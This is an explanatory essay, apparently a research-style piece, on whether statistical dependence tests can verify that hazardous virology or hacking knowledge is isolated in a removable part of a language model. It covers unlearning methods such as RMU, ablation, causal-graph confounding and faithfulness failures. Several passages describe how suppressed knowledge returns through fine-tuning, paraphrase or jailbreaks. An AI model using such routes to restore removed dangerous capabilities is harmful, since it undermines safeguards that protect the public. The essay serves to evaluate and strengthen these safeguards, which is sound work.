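# Can dependence statistics verify that hazardous knowledge is isolated within a neural network?

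## What does it mean to say that hazardous knowledge is isolated in a network?

In research on large language models, knowledge isolation means trying to confine what a model knows about a dangerous subject, usually virology or computer hacking, to one part of its network. A developer could then remove that part and leave the rest working. There are now several training methods intended to do this. A related family of techniques, machine unlearning, is intended to remove such knowledge from a model that has already been trained, usually without confining it to one part first.

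Either promise needs evidence, and statistical evidence would be relatively easy to gather. A researcher records the network's internal activity while it answers dangerous questions, computes correlations or some measure of shared information, and looks for signs that the answers depend on anything outside the designated part. Whether these statistics can support a claim of isolation depends on what "isolated" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

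### The parts of a network

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. It computes these scores using its parameters, also called weights. These are numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. A model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, but researchers testing the model record its activations, which are the numbers the network computes from those parameters anew for each input.

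Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. The MLP contains thousands of units called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the incoming activations and adds to the outgoing ones. A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs, called experts, side by side in a layer, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models that Jin, Ma and colleagues worked on in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), has 40 layers with 256 experts each, and the router picks eight of a layer's experts for each token.

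The removable part can take different forms. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set aside a few attention heads and MLP neurons in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small extra MLPs in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, and Jin and colleagues add experts. A developer removes the part by deleting it or setting it to zero, which researchers call ablation.

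### Why a developer would want a removable part

Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. Some facts that help a laboratory make a vaccine could also help someone make a weapon, so a developer who ships one model to everybody has to give both groups that knowledge or neither. Roland and colleagues call this the dual-use dilemma and propose access control, which gives different users models with different capabilities. Their gold standard is to train a separate model for each kind of user, on data that leaves out the subjects that user should not have. But five kinds of user would then require five training runs, which is too expensive for the largest models. It would be far cheaper to train a single network with a removable part, then give trusted users the whole network and the public what remains after ablation.

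Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had already suggested a similar arrangement for unlearning, with the unlearned model for ordinary users and the original for approved ones such as virologists and security professionals. Companies now offer tiered access by other means. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes generally available models whose safeguards block most cybersecurity work, and a programme that gives vetted professionals access with fewer blocking classifiers. These classifiers screen what passes between user and model, but the knowledge stays in the model. That may be enough while the company runs the model on its own servers. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without the classifiers, so the case for removing the knowledge itself is strongest for open-weight models.

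### One test and four variables

The standard test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous facts themselves would be hazardous. To check that these questions are a good proxy, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish, and found that a model scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

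Suppose a test question asks which of four filters holds back particles of a certain virus (a harmless stand-in for a hazardous question), and the correct answer is C. The hazard variable H is the correct answer coded as a number, so H = 3 here and may be 1 for the next question drawn from the test. The designated part M is the set of neurons, heads, modules or experts that supposedly hold the hazardous knowledge. In a statistical test, M stands for their activations while the network reads the question. R is the rest of the network. The output Y is the model's answer, so Y = 3 if the model scores option C highest. Some researchers instead use the model's score for the correct option as Y, which also captures near misses.

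If the model knows the subject, Y follows H from question to question. Otherwise, Y is unrelated to H and matches it a quarter of the time by chance.

### Covariance and causal graphs

Covariance puts a number on "follows". It is the average product of two variables' deviations from their means:

Cov(H, Y) = E[(H − E[H]) · (Y − E[Y])]

where E stands for the average over questions. Option letters have no natural order, so the codes 1 to 4 suit this formula badly; a test with two options, coded −1 and +1 and each correct half the time, suits it better. There the average of H is zero, and the covariance reduces to the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time has a covariance of 0.8 with the answer key, and a guesser has a covariance of 0. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1.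 Independence is a stronger condition than zero covariance. It requires that knowing one variable change nothing at all about the probabilities of the other, whereas covariance registers only the straight-line part of a relationship.

None of this shows what causes what. Researchers represent causes with causal graphs, in which each variable is a dot and an arrow runs from a cause to each variable it directly affects. Larger graphs combine three patterns.

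In a chain, H → M → Y, H influences Y through M. H and Y are dependent, but once M is known, H provides no further information about Y. Influence through M is called mediation, and it is full mediation if H has no other route to Y.

In a common-cause pattern, M ← L → R, one variable drives two others. If longer questions (L is question length) increase the activations of both M and R, those activations will be correlated even though neither affects the other. The correlation disappears among questions of equal length.

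A collider, M → Y ← R, behaves the opposite way. Two causes share one effect, and fixing that effect can make the causes dependent even if they were independent before. Suppose M and R each supply the right answer to half the questions, independently of each other, and the model is right whenever at least one of them does. Among the questions the model gets right, R always succeeds where M fails, but only half the time where M succeeds.

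An arrow out of H is shorthand, because the network receives the wording of the question and never the answer key. "H → M" means that M's activations come to carry the right answer.

### Three claims under one word

A developer who says that hazardous knowledge is isolated in M can reasonably mean that R contributes nothing to the hazardous capability beyond what it would have contributed if the network had never seen the hazardous material. The literal claim, that the capability depends only on M, is false of every language model. To answer a multiple-choice question about viruses, a network has to use R to parse English and compare the four options. R may also hold ordinary school biology, which is often enough to rule out a silly option.

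The standard for successful removal is a reference model trained without the hazardous data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines this formally. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Training involves chance, so retraining on D without F yields a probability distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if it yields the same distribution, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions, in parameters or in behaviour, stays below some tolerance τ. A score of zero on the forbidden subject is therefore the wrong target, because a retrained model may still answer some of the questions partly or wholly right.

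Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for this. They object that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, because its questions do not correspond to any precisely specified set of training documents. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the reference model, because someone has to decide which documents count as hazardous. Shilov and colleagues trained two filtered models, one without Wikipedia's biology articles and one that also lacked its articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environmental sciences. Both choices are defensible, so anyone who claims isolation should specify which such model they are measuring against.

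With the reference model in place, the three claims are these.

- The statistical claim: on a given test distribution, Y is independent of H once M is known, written Y ⟂ H | M. Someone who has M's activations cannot improve a prediction of the model's answer by looking at the answer key.
- The interventional claim: with M ablated, Y tracks H no better than the reference model's answers do.
- The recoverability claim: given further training on hazardous material, the ablated network relearns no faster than the reference model, with speed measured in tokens or training steps.

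An artificial example shows how they can differ. A network answers the two-option test by one rule. Its answer follows M whenever M gives a signal, and otherwise follows w × R, where w is a single weight. If w × R is also zero, the network picks either option with equal probability. When M gives a signal, it is right 90% of the time. Ablation removes that signal.

| Network | What R holds | Accuracy with M ablated | Reference model | Statistical | Interventional | Recoverability |
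|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | a second copy, right 90% of the time; w = 1 | 90% | 50% | holds | fails | fails |
| Locked | the same copy; w = 0 | 50% | 50% | holds | holds | fails |
| Empty | nothing about H | 50% | 50% | holds | holds | holds |
| Textbook | general biology, right 60% of the time; w = 1 | 60% | 60% | fails | holds | holds |

The statistical claim is neither necessary nor sufficient for isolation. In the first three networks M always gives a signal, so Y equals M and the claim holds whatever R contains. Yet the Backup network is as dangerous after ablation as before, and the Locked network, though it passes the ablation test, regains the whole capability after a little training that moves w away from zero. In the Textbook network M gives no signal on a fifth of the questions, and the answers to those come from the general biology in R. H therefore helps to predict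 Y even when M is known, so the statistical claim fails, although the developer has achieved everything that removal could achieve.

The other two claims are more closely related. If the ablated network already scores above the reference model, it has less to relearn, so when the interventional claim fails, the recoverability claim normally fails too. The Locked network shows that the recoverability claim can fail even when the interventional claim holds.

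### The locked network in practice

Something close to the Locked network occurs in real models. The best-known case is RMU, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP. RMU designates no removable part. It fine-tunes a finished model, which means training it further, with two goals at one chosen layer:

forget loss = average of ‖a(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous text

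retain loss = average of ‖a(t) − a₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of ordinary text

Here a(t) is the layer's activation vector in the model under training, a₀(t) is the same vector in the original model, u is a random direction picked once at the start, and c is a scale factor. Training changes only three layers and minimises the forget loss plus a multiple of the retain loss. Hazardous text then produces large, meaningless activations that are of little use to later layers, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before.

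On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, although its virology section fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing gives. Li and colleagues then checked for remaining knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the correct answer from a layer's activations. They trained the probes on half the questions and tested them on the other half, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. Such a probe is a dependence statistic that tests whether a weighted sum of the activations can still detect H. Li and colleagues took the result as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge superficially.

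Fine-tuning, unlike probing, suggests that the knowledge remained. When Li and colleagues trained a treated model on hacking texts from the forget data, its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. That experiment used a different model, Mistral-7B, and the first version of the method, so it does not directly contradict the probe results. Training on hacking texts could also have taught the model the subject afresh. Comparison with a reference model resolves this ambiguity. Shilov and colleagues compared small models trained on Wikipedia and found that one treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology text to return to an ordinary model's level on biology, while the two filtered models needed 85 and 92 million. Any model will relearn the subject with enough text, so the difference in the amount needed measures how much knowledge RMU had left behind.

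Jin and colleagues removed the ambiguity in another way. They applied RMU to Qwen3.5, which cut its biology score from 83.2% to 44.1%, and then ran ordinary instruction training on data with the life-science subsets removed. After 250 million tokens the score was 78.3%, so training with almost no biology had restored 34 of the 39 lost points. Those points probably came from knowledge that was still in the model's weights after RMU.

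*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies suppression in a toy network that reports which attributes are present in an input. The network learns to stop reporting one attribute. The experimenters then move that attribute's bias, a single number added to its output, back towards its old value and measure how the report changes. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that stronger suppression need not mean better removal.

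### Which claim the promises need

The answer depends on what an adversary can do with the model. If a company keeps the weights and lets the public only send prompts, it needs the interventional claim to hold for every prompt a determined user might try, but WMDP is one fixed set of questions in one format. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which paraphrase, translation or a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safeguards) often recovered supposedly forgotten material.

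If users can fine-tune the model or download it, the developer needs the recoverability claim. Li and colleagues' threat model was a closed service, where the provider can apply unlearning as the last step before serving, and they said that RMU does not deal with relearning in open models. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), makes a similar distinction. It counts suppressed behaviour as a defence against outsiders who can only query the model under standard conditions. For a defence against everyone, including people who hold the weights, it requires equivalence to a model that never saw the data, which it describes as an open problem for large models.

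Access control that works by removing parts of a network should meet the stricter standard, at least when the public version is released as weights. Roland and colleagues therefore test their ablated models by fine-tuning them on about half a million tokens from the removed subject, and they warn that with much more data than that, even filtered models should partly recover. Matching the reference model also doesn't guarantee safety, because if a capable model can work out something dangerous from general biology, the reference model can too.

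The statistical claim matters for security only as an easier-to-test substitute for claims such as recoverability. Testing recoverability requires training a reference model and then fine-tuning both networks, possibly for tens of millions of tokens, while testing Y ⟂ H | M requires only a set of questions and a recording of the intact network answering them. The substitute is useful only if patterns of dependence in those recordings provide reliable information about the routes by which the answer reached the output.

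## What do marginal and partial dependence say about where a capability runs?

One way to find out whether recordings reveal routes is to start from a network whose routes are already known, and calculate what a researcher would record from it. This is easiest for a linear network, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise:

M = aH + noise

R = bH + noise

Y = cM + dR + noise

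H and the three noise terms are independent of one another, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The weights a and b set how strongly M and R reflect the right answer, and c and d set how strongly M and R affect the output. Each noise term stands for everything about a question, other than its answer, that changes the variable. A real M or R consists of thousands of activations that follow no such simple formula, so this is only a sketch of a network, but every statistic in it can be calculated exactly.

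H has two routes to the output. Weights along a route multiply, so the route through M contributes ac and the route through R contributes bd. If the developer deletes M, bd is what remains, so bd is the leak. (If the reference model has a bd of its own, only the excess over it counts.)

### Two covariances

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives Y = (ac + bd)H plus terms unrelated to H, so

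cov(H,Y) = ac + bd

This marginal covariance measures the model's capability in the subject. It can't show where that capability runs, because it adds the contributions of the two routes. With a = c = 1, a leak of 0.2 raises it from 1 to 1.2, but so does raising c to 1.2 with no leak.

The partial covariance compares only questions on which M takes the same value. *Covariance estimation in decomposable Gaussian graphical models* (2009) gives the formula for Gaussian variables, which jointly follow the bell curve. With a single variable held fixed, it is

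cov(H,Y | M) = cov(H,Y) − cov(H,M) · cov(M,Y) / var(M)

For variables that are linear but not Gaussian, the same formula gives the covariance that remains after subtracting from H and Y whatever a straight line through M predicts. In the linear network, cov(H,M) = a, var(M) = a² + 1 and cov(M,Y) = c(a² + 1) + abd. Therefore

cov(H,Y | M) = ac + bd − a · [c(a² + 1) + abd] / (a² + 1) = bd / (1 + a²)

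This covariance excludes the route through M, so it bears on isolation, unlike the marginal covariance. Substituting for R in the last equation gives Y = cM + bdH + noise. Among questions with the same M, cM is constant, so Y depends on H only through the leak, bdH.

The divisor 1 + a² appears because fixing M reduces H's variance from 1 to 1/(1 + a²), since M already reveals much of the answer. The better M carries the hazardous knowledge, the smaller the partial covariance produced by a leak of a given size. For example, a leak of 0.2 produces a partial covariance of 0.1 when a = 1, but only 0.02 when a = 3.

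### Three networks with the same designated part

Now keep a = c = 1 and change only R.

| Network | b | d | cov(H,R) | cov(R,Y) | cov(H,Y) | cov(H,Y) given M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle copy: R carries H, Y ignores R | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Leak: R carries H, Y uses R | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Clean: R carries nothing about H | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

A researcher who probed R for the right answer would get the same result for the idle copy and the leak, because cov(H,R) is 0.5 in both, and would need the partial covariance to tell them apart.

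Correlating R with the output doesn't help either. In the idle copy, R and Y have a covariance of 0.5 even though R has no effect on Y, because H drives both. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates the same problem with invented data on two genes that correlate equally strongly with a trait. Knocking out gene A lowers the trait, but knocking out gene B doesn't change it, because B and the trait only share a cause. R in the idle copy is like gene B. In the clean network, R does affect the output but carries no hazardous knowledge.

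So dependence between R and H does not prove a leak, but it is still a warning to anyone who plans to release the weights, because the idle copy is a linear version of the Locked network.

Independence between R and H also doesn't prove isolation. In this model, cov(H,R) = 0 does rule out a leak, but only because H reaches R by a single arrow, so zero covariance forces b to be zero. If M also fed into R, the two contributions to R could cancel and leave no covariance while R still passed H on. R might also compute the answer only when M is inactive, and recordings of the intact network would then never show it.

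### What to hold fixed

With more than two or three variables, researchers usually collect the covariances in a matrix, with a row and a column for each variable. Structure learning, the field that tries to recover causal graphs from data, uses both this matrix and its inverse, called the concentration matrix. *Gaussian Graphical Models* (2017) shows that, for Gaussian variables, a zero in the covariance matrix means that two variables are marginally independent, while a zero in the inverse means that they are independent given all the other variables in the matrix.

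For the linear network the entries are as follows, with the values for the leak network beside the formulas.

| Pair | Covariance | In the leak network | Entry in the inverse | In the leak network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and M | a | 1 | −a | −1 |
| H and R | b | 0.5 | −b | −0.5 |
| H and Y | ac + bd | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| M and R | ab | 0.5 | cd | 0.4 |
| M and Y | c(1 + a²) + abd | 2.2 | −c | −1 |
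| R and Y | abc + d(1 + b²) | 1.0 | −d | −0.4 |

Either matrix can have a zero where the other does not. In the clean network, M and R have a covariance of 0, but their entry in the inverse is 0.4, because Y is a collider between them and the inverse entry measures their dependence with Y held fixed. In the idle copy, the covariance is 0.5 and the inverse entry is 0. Such disagreement is normal. *A partial orthogonalization method for simulating covariance and concentration graph matrices* (2018) notes that, for most Gaussian distributions, either a covariance graph or a concentration graph can represent the independences, but not both.

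The row for H and Y is easy to misread because its inverse entry is zero whatever the four weights are. The entry measures dependence with all the other variables held fixed, including R, and holding R fixed blocks the route that the researcher is looking for. Someone who recorded every part of the network and inverted the whole matrix would find a zero between H and Y for every network in this family, including one in which H affects Y only through R and not through M.

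Testing for isolation therefore requires holding M fixed but not R. The researcher should drop R and invert the covariance matrix of H, M and Y alone. In the inverse, the entry for H and Y is zero for the idle copy and the clean network, and −0.17 for the leak.

The −0.17 and the partial covariance of 0.1 describe the same leak on different scales. Inverting the H and Y block of the concentration matrix gives their covariances with M fixed (*A review of Gaussian Markov models for conditional independence*, 2016). The distinction matters when comparing formulas between papers. *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) works through a three-variable model with a direct arrow from the first variable to the last. It lists the conditional covariance as minus the arrow's weight, with no divisor, but that is the entry in the concentration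 matrix. Both quantities are zero under the same conditions.

Uhler and colleagues also make a point that supports testing networks this way. If the causal order of the variables is known, finding the arrows only requires ordinary tests of whether single weights are zero. Otherwise, an algorithm has to try many conditioning sets and can go wrong in many places. We know a network's order because the question comes before the activations, which come before the answer. But the weight tested here is bd, which in a real network is a total over every route through R.

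### A false alarm from a shared cause

In the linear network, the noise in M was independent of the noise in Y. Real networks lack this independence because both parts read the same question, and many features of its wording will affect both.

Take a two-option test and let U record which option is longer. Suppose that length has nothing to do with correctness, that U raises or lowers M's activation, and that the model also leans towards longer options through circuits in R. Leaving out the other noise,

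M = aH + U

Y = cM + eU

where U has variance 1 and is independent of H. R passes on the length of the options and nothing about the right answer, so every path from H to Y runs through M. But cov(H,Y) = ac and cov(M,Y) = c(a² + 1) + e, so the partial covariance is

cov(H,Y | M) = ac − a · [c(a² + 1) + e] / (a² + 1) = −ea / (a² + 1)

For a = 1 and e = 0.5, this is −0.25 even though the network has no leak. That is two and a half times the size of the real leak in the table.

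The cause is the collider H → M ← U. Among questions where M = 0, for example, H and U must offset each other. Where H is 1, U must be −1, and the lean towards longer options lowers Y by 0.5. H appears to influence the output, although it only indicates the value of U.

A negative partial covariance doesn't mean the alarm is false, because a real leak also makes it negative when b and d have opposite signs. A shared cause can also hide a leak, because the partial covariance is zero when both are present and bd equals ea.

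The remedy is to hold U fixed as well as M, but someone must first think of U and measure it. *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown* (2020) states that the measured covariates must account for everything that affects both the mediators and the outcome. It adds that data cannot test this assumption and that randomising the treatment does not remove the need for it, so it recommends adjusting for every measurement of the mediators and outcome taken before treatment. A language model has no obvious counterpart to those measurements. A researcher could instead adjust for features of the question, such as its length, topic, format and vocabulary, but would have no way to know when the list was complete.

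M also needs noise of its own. In the two equations above, M and U determine H exactly, so given both, H has no variation left that could covary with Y. If M has a further noise term with variance 1, the adjustment works. The partial covariance given M and U is then zero without a leak and bd/(1 + a²) with a leak, as in the original model.

The covariates have to be things that H does not influence. This rules out R's activations, even though U reaches the output through them and adjusting for them would avoid the search for U. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026) point out in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* that when the covariates include something the treatment affects, the test no longer counts effects that pass through it. Adjusting for R's activations would remove the false alarm but also hide any real leak, which is the same mistake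 as inverting the whole matrix.

### The classical rule for full mediation

Psychologists made this kind of inference long before anyone tried it on neural networks. The best-known procedure, from *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986), uses three regressions, each of which fits one variable as a weighted sum of others. The first fits the mediator from the cause, the second fits the outcome from the cause, and the third fits the outcome from both the cause and the mediator. Mediation is "perfect" if the cause has an effect in the first two regressions but none in the third, and the mediator has an effect in the third.

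In the linear network, H's weight is a in the first regression, ac + bd in the second and bd in the third, so perfect mediation means bd = 0. In the leak network, these weights are 1, 1.2 and 0.2. Baron and Kenny thought that a large drop, like this one from 1.2 to 0.2, was often a more realistic aim than zero, since most of what psychologists study has several causes. That is reasonable for showing that a mediator matters, but a developer who promises that M can be removed has to care about the remaining 0.2.

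Baron and Kenny (1986) named two assumptions, that the researcher measures the mediator without error and that the outcome does not cause the mediator. They did not list the absence of confounding by shared causes. In a history of the method, Kenny (2024) recalls that he and Charles Judd had included that assumption in a 1981 version, and that the journal's editor asked for a shorter discussion of assumptions in 1986. The 1986 paper became by far the most cited of the early papers, but Kenny thinks people would do better to cite the 1981 one.

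Structure learning has a stricter version of the rule, which Gregory Cooper published in 1997 as Local Causal Discovery. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) proves a general form of it. In the present notation, suppose that M does not cause H, and that the data show three things:

- H and M are dependent.
- M and Y are dependent.
- H and Y are independent given M.

Then M causes Y, H has no route to Y that avoids M, and M and Y have no hidden shared cause.

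The proof works by elimination. Since H and Y are independent given M, no arrow joins them. The two dependences require a link between H and M and another between M and Y. The link between H and M must point into M, because M does not cause H. If the link between M and Y also pointed into M, then M would be a collider, and H and Y would be dependent given M. So the second link must point from M to Y. A hidden shared cause of M and Y would also have an arrow into M, so the same argument excludes it.

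Geneticists have used this rule on a large scale. Chen, Emmert-Streib and Storey (2007), in *Harnessing naturally randomized transcription to infer regulatory relationships among genes*, crossed two strains of yeast, which randomised the DNA that each of 112 offspring lines inherited. Among 6,216 genes, they looked for cases where a stretch of DNA affected one gene's activity only through another gene. They reported 4,394 such relationships and estimated that about 6% were false. The method missed some true relationships because it is designed to draw no conclusion where there is a shared cause. Chen and colleagues recovered *GPA1* and *AMN1*, two genes that earlier experiments had identified as regulators, only with an extended version of the method that allows for hidden shared causes.

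According to the newest statement of the rule, by Huber and colleagues, if H is as good as random and influences M, then Y ⟂ H | M holds if and only if M fully mediates H's effect on Y and M and Y have no unmeasured shared cause. This is consistent with the warning that data cannot test for shared causes, because the independence can confirm their absence only together with full mediation. If the test fails, we cannot tell which condition failed. Huber and colleagues reanalysed two randomised trials, one of therapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan and one of information about social norms in Saudi Arabia. The test failed in both, and either a direct effect or a shared cause could be responsible.

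An alternative test by Kwon and Roth (2024) tolerates shared causes. It checks whether any fully mediated process could have produced the data. This avoids the false alarm that shared causes can create, but a pass shows only that full mediation is possible.

For a test of hazardous knowledge, the rule's assumptions amount to the following.

- Causes run one way, from H to M to Y. This holds while a model reads a question and picks one option. It can fail when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the text it has written then feeds back into M.
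- Nothing else drives both H and Y. If the test's authors tended to make correct options longer and the model leans towards long options, H and Y will be dependent given M without any knowledge of virology in R. Shuffling the options doesn't help, since the long option moves together with the right answer.
- M responds to H, and H still varies among questions with the same M. Otherwise there is nothing to compare.
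- The researcher records M without error. With a = c = 1 and no leak, adding measurement noise of variance 1 to M produces a partial covariance of 0.33. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that researchers can measure a network's variables with perfect precision, which is a real advantage over psychology. But the error returns if the researcher boils M's thousands of activations down to one probe score.
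- The sample is not selected by its results. Analysing only the questions that the model got right would break this.
- The causal graph obeys the Markov condition: once a variable's direct causes are fixed, it is independent of everything that it does not itself affect.
- The data are faithful to the graph, so that independence reflects a missing path and not, say, two paths that cancel.

Even when all of these hold, the conclusion covers only the values of M that occur in the recordings. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect a violation that would appear only at other values, though they consider such violations unlikely in most applications. These violations are a central worry for isolation, because ablation may set M to a value it never takes in the intact network. The Backup network, in which R produces the answer only if M gives no signal, passes the test for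 this reason.

Most of the assumptions protect against false alarms, so a developer whose test result is zero has less reason to worry about them. But the developer's argument does depend on faithfulness, because without it the result can be zero even when a path through R is in full use.

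## When does a working pathway leave no correlation?

Faithfulness and the causal Markov condition are the two assumptions that connect causal graphs to data, and both concern open and blocked paths. A chain or common cause is open, meaning that it carries dependence, unless we condition on its middle variable. A collider is blocked unless we condition on it or on something it affects. A longer path is open only if every chain, common cause and collider along it is open.

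Under the Markov condition, two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. Faithfulness is the converse condition, that they are dependent if any path between them is open. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) gives the slogans "no correlation without causation" for the Markov condition and "no causation without correlation" for faithfulness.

If a test finds that H and Y are dependent given M, the Markov condition implies that some path between them is open, whether it is a leak or a shared cause. But the condition implies nothing about paths if the test finds independence. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) points out that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any pattern of independence. The Markov condition predicts independence only where every path between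 two variables is blocked, and a direct arrow can't be blocked because it has no middle variable to condition on. Arguing from "no dependence" to "no path" therefore relies on faithfulness, which can fail in several ways.

### Routes that cancel

The classic example comes from a 1976 paper by Hesslow. Birth-control pills raise the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) through a chemical in the blood. They also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which causes clots. If the two effects are equally large, women who take the pill get clots exactly as often as women who don't, even though the pill affects their risk in both ways.

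The same thing can happen inside R. Split it into two components that both carry the right answer and that push the output in opposite directions:

M = H + noise

R₁ = H + noise

R₂ = H + noise

Y = M + 0.2R₁ − 0.2R₂ + noise

As before, H and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The routes through R have strengths of +0.2 and −0.2.

| What the researcher does | Covariance of H and Y |
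|---|---|
| Records the intact network | 1.0 |
| Holds M fixed | 0 |
| Deletes M | 0 |
| Deletes M and R₂ | 0.2 |
| Deletes M and reverses the sign of R₂'s weight | 0.4 |
| Holds M and R₁ fixed | −0.07 |

The network passes the test of Y ⟂ H | M. It also passes the ablation test, because no information about H reaches the output once M is removed. It is another Locked network. Altering either route exposes the capability. Deleting R₁ instead of R₂ gives a covariance of −0.2, so the model leans towards the wrong option. On a two-option test, this identifies the right option equally well.

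The last row shows how a researcher could notice the problem. Fixing R₁ blocks its route, so nothing cancels the effect through R₂. *Weakening faithfulness* (Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer, 2016) describes a network of the same shape, in which one cause affects one outcome by two balanced routes. The PC algorithm, a standard method of structure learning, finds that the cause and the outcome are independent and wrongly returns a graph in which the outcome causes both intermediate variables. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2006) proposes a more cautious version that tests further combinations of fixed variables. Here it would find that H and Y are independent given M alone, and also given M, R₁ and R₂ together. Under faithfulness, an intermediate variable cannot belong to one such combination and be absent from another, so the algorithm marks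 the place as unfaithful and leaves the direction of the arrows there undecided.

This only works if the researcher records R₁ and R₂ separately. If the researcher reduces R to its total contribution to the output, 0.2R₁ − 0.2R₂, the result is unrelated to H, and no test on it will reveal the two routes. Zhang and Spirtes make a similar point about the pill. With only three variables (pill, pregnancy and thrombosis), the cancellation is undetectable because the data also fit another graph. If the researcher adds a variable between pregnancy and thrombosis, such as the speed of blood flow, no faithful graph fits and the cancellation becomes detectable. Zhang and Spirtes prove that, given the Markov condition and one other weak assumption, an undetectable failure requires a triangle, meaning three variables that are all directly linked.

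### An answer split between two components

Dependence can also disappear without any cancelling routes. Zhang and Spirtes adapt an example from Judea Pearl in which someone flips two fair coins. If the coins match, a bell rings with probability 0.2, and otherwise with probability 0.8. Seeing only one of the coins tells you nothing about whether the bell will ring, because it rings half the time whether that coin shows heads or tails. Yet the two coins together determine the probability that it rings. The underlying rule is exclusive-or, in which the outcome depends on whether two inputs differ.

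Two components can hide an answer H, which is +1 or −1, in this way. The first, R₁, is +1 or −1 depending on some irrelevant feature of the question, such as whether it has an even number of words. The second is R₂ = H × R₁. If R₁ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the answer, each component matches H half the time, so neither alone carries any information about the answer. Their product is H × R₁², which equals H because R₁² is always 1.

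A researcher who searches R for hazardous knowledge one component at a time will find nothing. A linear probe trained on both components will also fail, because any weighted sum of R₁ and R₂ has zero covariance with H. This limits what anyone can conclude from failed linear probes, including those used to check RMU in the WMDP paper. If the output uses the product, a test of H against Y will catch it, because the two components have been combined by then. Exclusive-or therefore mainly hides a copy of the knowledge that the output doesn't use.

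The output test can also miss a working pathway, though this requires a more unusual network. A model might pick the right option when a question is in one format and the wrong option when it is in another. If half the test questions are in each format, H and Y have zero covariance, but a user who has noticed the pattern can still get every answer.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) offers a partial remedy. Standard algorithms rely on what Ramsey and colleagues call adjacency-faithfulness, the assumption that two variables joined by an arrow remain dependent whatever else the researcher holds fixed. The coins and the bell violate this assumption. The paper replaces it with 2-adjacency faithfulness, which allows two joined variables to be independent as a pair, as long as a dependence appears when they are examined together with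 a third.

Marx and colleagues call a variable X 2-associated with a pair {Y, Z} if any two of the three are dependent once the researcher fixes the third, whatever other variables are also fixed. 2-adjacency faithfulness then requires that, for every arrow between X and Y, either X and Y are dependent whatever the researcher fixes, or X is 2-associated with a pair that includes Y. The bell example meets this condition because the bell depends on the first coin once we know the second. They prove that every such group of three contains a collider, though the data may not reveal which of the three it is. In a neural network, the order of computation usually identifies it.

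They also point to experiments on continuous variables, which are more like activations than coins are. A general test of dependence missed the relationship when applied to pairs of variables but reliably found it when applied to three together.

Testing pairs is only a partial remedy because the answer may be spread across more than two components. If H is the product of three components, any two of them are uninformative, so testing pairs fails too. Marx and colleagues say it is unknown how often real data contain structures that need more than three variables to detect. Their assumption does not help with the pill when there are only three variables, although it does allow some cancellations along longer routes to be detected. The number of tests also grows quickly with group size. The 10,240 experts in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B form about 52 million pairs and 179 billion groups of three.

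### A shared cause that hides a leak

The third failure involves the same shared cause that produced a false alarm earlier: U, which records the longer of two options. H and U are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and independent of each other. Suppose that

M = H + U

Y = cM + 0.5H + 0.5U

where the last two terms reach the output through R. Since H + U is M, the second equation simplifies to Y = (c + 0.5)M. Anyone who knows M knows Y exactly, so H cannot improve the prediction, and Y ⟂ H | M holds. But deleting M's contribution leaves Y = 0.5H + 0.5U, which still carries H.

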